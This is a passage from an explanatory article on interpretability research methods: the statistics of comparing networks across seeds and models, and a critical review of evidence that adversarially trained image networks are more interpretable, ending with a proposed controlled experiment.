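Scoring thousands of units gives a precise average for one network, but a claim about a training method must also account for variation between networks trained from different random initializations. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.02. With 2,520 units from one network, the standard error for the training method is about 0.022, and scoring every unit would hardly reduce it. Taking 504 units from each of five networks requires the same number of responses and reduces the error to about 0.012.

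Colin and colleagues used one trained network per model and repeated only the SAE training with a new seed. They report that the pointing scores differ between models (p < 0.001). The test treats each score as an observation, so it is good evidence that these six networks differ, but it doesn't show how a second ViT-B or a second CLIP would score.

A permutation test shows how many networks are needed for a firm claim about two training methods. With three networks from each method, there are 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three. Even if every network from method A scores higher than every network from method B, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four from each, there are 70 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. For large models, training eight networks may be too expensive. In that case, the results support a claim only about the particular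 networks tested, unless smaller versions show that the difference between methods is much larger than the variation between seeds.

### Correlations across six models

The number of networks also limits attempts to explain why some models are more interpretable. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. In the six-model study, the pointing and plausibility scores give almost the same order. ViT-B and ViT-S swap places, as do SigLIP and DINOv2, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.886. If the rankings were unrelated, all 720 possible orders would be equally likely. Twelve of them agree at least this well, and 12 are equally close to the exact reverse, so the two-sided p-value is 24/720, or 0.033. The next lower value, 0.829, has a p-value of 0.058. Six models therefore need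 a correlation of about 0.89 to reach significance at the 5% level, as a table from the University of Washington confirms.

Colin and colleagues report four weaker correlations as significant. Locality correlates with agreement at 0.82, and three correlations of 0.84 or 0.85 link the interpretability scores to how closely a model matches people on broad similarity between objects. The p-values for these four, between 0.03 and 0.05, match a standard approximation that is unreliable for rank correlations across only six models. Locality's correlations with pointing and plausibility pass the exact threshold, but the team tested 11 properties against three scores, and we would expect one or two of those 33 correlations to pass by chance. The link with broad similarity was also weaker on a second dataset, at 0.60 to 0.71. It is reasonable to test this link on new models, but six are too few to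 establish it.

Failing to find a correlation is even weaker evidence. The correlation of −0.60 between plausibility and ImageNet accuracy has a rough 95% interval of −0.95 to 0.41, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relation, or a moderate positive correlation.

More models would help, because a correlation as strong as the −0.54 in the automated study of 835 vision models is significant only with 14 or more models, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. A study would need about 25 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Several versions of the same model add less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they share much of their training.

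## Putting one claim through several measures: adversarially trained networks

Researchers have often claimed that adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input, also makes the network more interpretable. Several teams have used different measures to test versions of this claim on image networks, with mixed results.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to fool a network, such as a photograph of a cat with faint noise that makes the network see a toaster. Adversarial training teaches the network to classify such examples correctly. For each image x with label y, the training procedure looks for the change δ that raises the loss most without exceeding a size limit ε. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The aim is to minimise the average over all images of

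max loss(x + δ, y), taken over every δ no larger than ε

The usual way to search for δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes several small steps that raise the loss, and it shrinks δ whenever δ exceeds the size limit. For the ImageNet networks discussed here, the size of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of size 3, spread evenly, would alter each value by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

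Researchers call the resulting networks robust. Robust networks usually classify ordinary images less accurately than networks trained without attacks, which complicates comparisons between the two.

### Where the claim came from

Much of the early evidence concerned saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists several studies in which robust networks had clearer maps. It also repeats one proposed explanation: a network that withstands attacks must rely on features that small changes don't affect, and because people also ignore such changes, the network's features should be closer to the ones people use.

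In a linear classifier, the connection is exact. The score for an image x is w·x, where w holds one weight per pixel, and the saliency map is w. The smallest change that brings the score to zero has size w·x / ‖w‖, which equals ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. For a given image, a classifier that is harder to fool therefore has a smaller θ, so its saliency map looks more like the image. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) confirms this link and shows that it weakens in nonlinear networks.

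A clear saliency map explains one output, but it doesn't show that any neuron responds to a single concept. According to *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022), earlier studies found that explanations of adversarially trained networks' internal features are less noisy, and that these networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

The usual reference for the claim is a 2019 paper by Engstrom and colleagues on robust representations, but later researchers cite it for different things. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, cite it to say that robust networks have neurons that match concepts people understand. Zimmermann and colleagues cite it to say that robust networks produce better synthetic images of what a unit responds to. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) lists "more robust networks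 are more interpretable" as a reported finding, without separating these meanings.

### Why superposition became the suspected link

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack. Normally few features are active at once, so overlapping features interfere little, but an attacker can slightly activate many features at the same time. If 100 features each overlap with the "toaster" direction by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the toaster reading, which may be enough to change the network's answer.

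If this is right, a network can become more robust by reducing superposition, which may also make its neurons easier to name. This would explain why robust networks seem more interpretable and why they are less accurate, since with less superposition they can represent fewer features.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then rebuild them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks became easier to attack. New networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs stored fewer features per neuron. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

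Superposition and vulnerability were not perfectly linked even here. Vulnerability dropped when the networks began storing features in opposed pairs, even though superposition had increased. The robust networks were also often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would suggest. Vulnerability therefore seems to depend on how features overlap as well as how many there are.

### Synthetic images helped, but photographs showed no clear gain

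The nine-model human study of 2023 included an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. In the forced-choice task with synthetic references, participants did substantially better on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. They also did significantly better on it than on every other model tested with synthetic images except GoogLeNet.

With photographs as references, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 83%. Zimmermann and colleagues give no separate figure for the robust network in their text, but they report that all nine models scored about 80%, with no practically relevant differences between them. Photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

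The gain with synthetic images may be due more to the images than to the units. In an ordinary network, adjusting pixels to activate a unit easily produces the kind of meaningless pattern an attacker would use. A robust network responds less to such patterns, so images made to activate its units have to show something more recognisable. If the robust network's units were much clearer, participants should also have done better with photographs.

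Lower accuracy may also explain part of the gain. Across the models in the study, scores with synthetic images tended to fall as classification accuracy rose, and adversarial training lowers accuracy. This evidence is weak because the study tested only seven models with synthetic images, including the robust ResNet-50 itself.

The photograph result doesn't rule out a benefit of a few points, which the study was too small to detect reliably. Guessing by elimination could also hide a difference, since Colin and colleagues measured the baseline for the ordinary ResNet-50 (60.0%) but not for the robust one. Suppose people also scored 83% with photographs for the robust network. If the baseline were 55%, they would achieve 62% of the possible improvement over guessing, compared with 57.5% for the ordinary network. If it were 65%, they would achieve 51%.

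### Images that a network treats as the same

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) applies a different human test to an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. The test starts with an image that strongly activates an output unit, such as the one for cups. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for images that keep the unit's response similar but differ as much as possible from the original at an earlier stage of the network. If people still see a cup in these images, they and the network are insensitive to similar differences.

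The team asked 25 people to choose the right category for each image from 12 options. Images from the robust network were easier to recognise than the ordinary network's when the algorithm maximised the difference in pixels. When it maximised the difference in a deep layer instead, the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier, so the robust network lost much of its advantage.

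This makes sense if adversarial training, which limits the effect of pixel changes, mostly improves how a network handles them. But the test concerns output units, whose meaning is already known, not the hidden units that people usually struggle to name. The search also didn't hold the response completely fixed. In the robust network, the response fell by about a third on average when the algorithm maximised the difference in pixels.

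### Lower reconstruction error in robust networks

In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis moved from toy networks to four ResNet-18 networks that another team had trained on ImageNet. One was an ordinary network, and the other three had been trained against attacks with size limits of 1, 3 and 5. They trained TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 8, 16 or 32 active entries on the outputs of each network's four main stages. Each SAE's dictionary had eight times as many entries as the layer had channels.

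The networks' activations had somewhat different ranges, so the team rescaled each network's activations using that network's average and spread. At each sparsity level, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error.

Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence of less superposition. When a layer of fixed size holds more features, an SAE has more to learn, more features are active on each image, and the features overlap more, which makes them harder to separate. They write that they could not think of any other change to a network that would lower the error.

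They also counted how many SAE entries were active on ordinary and attacked images. In the last stage, the average was 126 for ordinary images and 351 for images attacked with PGD, as expected if attacks work by activating many features slightly. A simpler, one-step attack barely raised the average, to 128. However, any unusual image might activate more entries, and the team did not report a comparison with random noise of the same size.

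### Could robust networks simply represent less?

Having fewer active features could also lower the error. The invented layers below each have 256 neurons, and every feature has its own neuron, so there is no superposition. All features are equally common and equally strong. The SAE has one entry for each feature but can use only 8 at a time.

| Layer (invented) | Features | Active per image | Activity the SAE misses | Effective features |
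|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 60% | 100 |
| Robust, with fewer features | 50 | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Robust, with more features | 200 | 10 | 20% | 200 |

The SAE misses 12 of the 20 active features in the ordinary layer, but only 2 of 10 in either robust layer. Its error is two thirds lower in the robust layers, even though none of the layers has superposition. A lower error at fixed sparsity therefore shows that a layer is easier to reconstruct from a few directions, but does not show what makes it easier.

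There are good reasons to think robust networks represent less. Some features, such as a fine texture that often appears with one class, help with classification but stop working after a small change to the image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) argues that training against larger changes leaves a network with fewer of these features to learn. A network that drops them will probably lose some accuracy, as robust networks usually do.

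The toy networks behaved similarly. They all had 20 neurons, so storing fewer features per neuron meant storing fewer features altogether. A defender of the superposition account could say that this is how superposition falls, because when a network has more features than neurons, dropping some features also reduces the overlap among the rest. Both explanations can then be true.

If adversarial training keeps the same features and separates them better, a person can understand more of what the ordinary network does. If it mainly removes features, the robust network is easier to understand partly because it does less. We can't tell which is true from the four ImageNet networks. Their error fell as robustness rose, but their accuracy probably fell too, and Gorton and Lewis do not report accuracy.

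Researchers could first compare each robust network with an ordinary one of equal accuracy. If the ordinary network had the same low error, the reduction would probably come from learning less. If its error stayed high, lower accuracy alone would not explain the result. Even then, the robust network might only have less irregular variation in its activations, since its training discourages it from responding to small details. Researchers could check this by comparing how much of the variation a few principal components capture in each network.

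### Effective features rise in some networks and fall in others

In December 2025, Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They trained networks ranging from one hidden layer to ResNet-18 on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), varying the number of classes, the width of the networks and the strength of the attacks. They then trained SAEs and calculated the effective number of features, a count of SAE entries weighted by their share of the activity.

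The prediction failed. On two-class tasks, adversarial training raised the count to as much as double that of the ordinary network. On ten-class tasks, it lowered the count by up to 60%, with the largest drops in early layers. With three classes, moderate attacks during training raised the count and stronger ones lowered it. The results also shifted towards a reduction on the harder clothing images.

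The effect of adversarial training also depended on network width. It lowered the count on every task in the smallest one-layer networks, with 8 neurons or 8 filters, but raised it even with ten classes in the largest, with 512 neurons or 64 filters. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the last layers had up to four times as many. This increase disappeared when the team cut the network to a quarter of its normal width.

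Bereska and colleagues explain this by comparing the demands of the task with the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one already at capacity has to drop some features. The explanation fits the main trends but not every result. Fully connected networks sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, and the evidence for the trends was weaker in these networks than in convolutional ones.

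A rising feature count also doesn't necessarily mean more superposition. If a layer of 512 neurons goes from 100 effective features to 200, each feature could still have its own neuron. Because the results are given as ratios to the ordinary network, they don't show whether the count exceeded the number of neurons.

### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks. Gorton and Lewis used a ResNet-18 that had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a much harder task than any in the later study. Bereska and colleagues' reasoning implies that such a network has little spare capacity and should lose features under adversarial training. The lower reconstruction error on ImageNet and the higher feature counts on two-class tasks could therefore both be correct.

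The two SAE measures can also give conflicting results for the same network. In the invented example, both robust layers have the same reconstruction error, but one has half as many effective features as the ordinary layer and the other has twice as many. The error at fixed sparsity depends mostly on how many features are active on each image, while the effective count depends on how many different features share the activity over the whole dataset. A robust network could therefore use more features overall but fewer at a time.

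The choice of SAE makes this harder to see. A TopK SAE has a fixed number of active entries, so a difference between networks has to appear in the error. Bereska and colleagues used SAEs with a penalty on activity, so both the error and the number of active entries can change. They report the effective count, which doesn't measure how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. A lower count could mean that the network has fewer features or that the SAE missed some.

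The studies also differ in scaling. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations, whereas the main text of the later study doesn't mention rescaling and uses a penalty of 0.1 throughout. If adversarial training makes a network's activations larger, feature splitting alone could raise the count, and if it makes them smaller, the count could fall. This might explain some of the rises and falls, but it is less clear why the effect would follow the number of classes so closely.

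The later study also measured features on both ordinary and attacked images, using stronger attacks for networks that had trained against stronger attacks. The team estimated the effect of adversarial training by fitting a single trend to both kinds of image. Attacks can activate many extra entries, so some of an increase could come from the images rather than the network. The gap between the two kinds of image was sometimes negligible and sometimes substantial. A separate trend for ordinary images would show how much the attacked images affect the estimate.

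None of these differences explains why people found no clear benefit in the test with photographs. That test scores single neurons, so adversarial training could reduce superposition without improving the scores if each feature is still spread over several neurons. It could also leave a network with fewer features that are no easier to recognise. Bereska and colleagues consider the reverse possibility, that robust networks have more features but replace shortcuts people can't interpret with features closer to human concepts. Their count can't test this because it doesn't measure whether people can name the features.

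### A comparison that would settle the claim

The table shows what each measure found and what is missing.

| Measure | Result | Main confound | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice with synthetic images (Zimmermann and colleagues) | Clear gain for the robust ResNet-50 | Robust networks produce better synthetic images | An ordinary network of equal accuracy |
| Forced choice with photographs (Zimmermann and colleagues) | No practically relevant gain | People can guess by elimination | Uninformative references for the robust network |
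| Recognising images a unit treats alike (Tausani and colleagues) | Gain for pixel changes, shrinking in deep layers | The output units already have known meanings | The same test on random hidden units |
| SAE reconstruction error (Gorton and Lewis) | Lower in more robust networks | Robust networks may have fewer active features | An ordinary network of equal accuracy |
| Effective feature count (Bereska and colleagues) | From 60% lower to twice as high in the main comparison | Larger activations and attacked images can raise the count | Rescaled activations and a separate trend for ordinary images |

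A better test would start with the narrower claim that, at equal accuracy, people understand randomly chosen units of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 better than those of an ordinary one. Researchers would train four sets of networks on ImageNet. The first would train against attacks with a size limit of 3, and the second would train normally for the full schedule. The third would also train normally, but on a shorter schedule that matches the accuracy of the first set and still includes the final phase of small updates. The fourth would train on images with random changes of size 3, to show whether any benefit requires attacks or only altered images.

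Each set would need at least four networks with different random starts, the minimum for a permutation test to reach significance at the 5% level. ResNet-18 is small enough to make training 16 networks practical.

Participants would judge 630 random neurons from each network, with one response per neuron, and would not know which network a neuron came from. If scores vary between networks of the same set by about 2 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference between two sets would be roughly 3.5 points. The references would be photographs, because synthetic images give robust networks an advantage unrelated to how clear their units are. A second group of participants would see uninformative references, to measure each network's baseline. Subtracting the baselines would add some error, so a study would need more networks to detect a very small effect. Some trials should also use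 photographs that activate the neuron only moderately, so the result doesn't depend entirely on extreme images.

The researchers would then repeat the test with random SAE entries from the same layers. They would rescale the activations and train SAEs with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels on each network. They would measure the explained variance and the effective number of features on ordinary images only.

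If the robust networks scored higher than the fully trained and the accuracy-matched ordinary networks, the claim would hold for this architecture and dataset. If they beat only the fully trained networks, the benefit would probably come from learning less. If they scored higher for neurons but not for SAE entries, that would suggest that adversarial training aligns features with neurons without making the features clearer.

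To test whether superposition is the cause, the researchers would repeat the comparison with fewer ImageNet classes and with wider networks, where Bereska and colleagues would expect the effective number of features to rise. If that number rose and people still understood the robust networks better, a smaller number of features could not be the reason.
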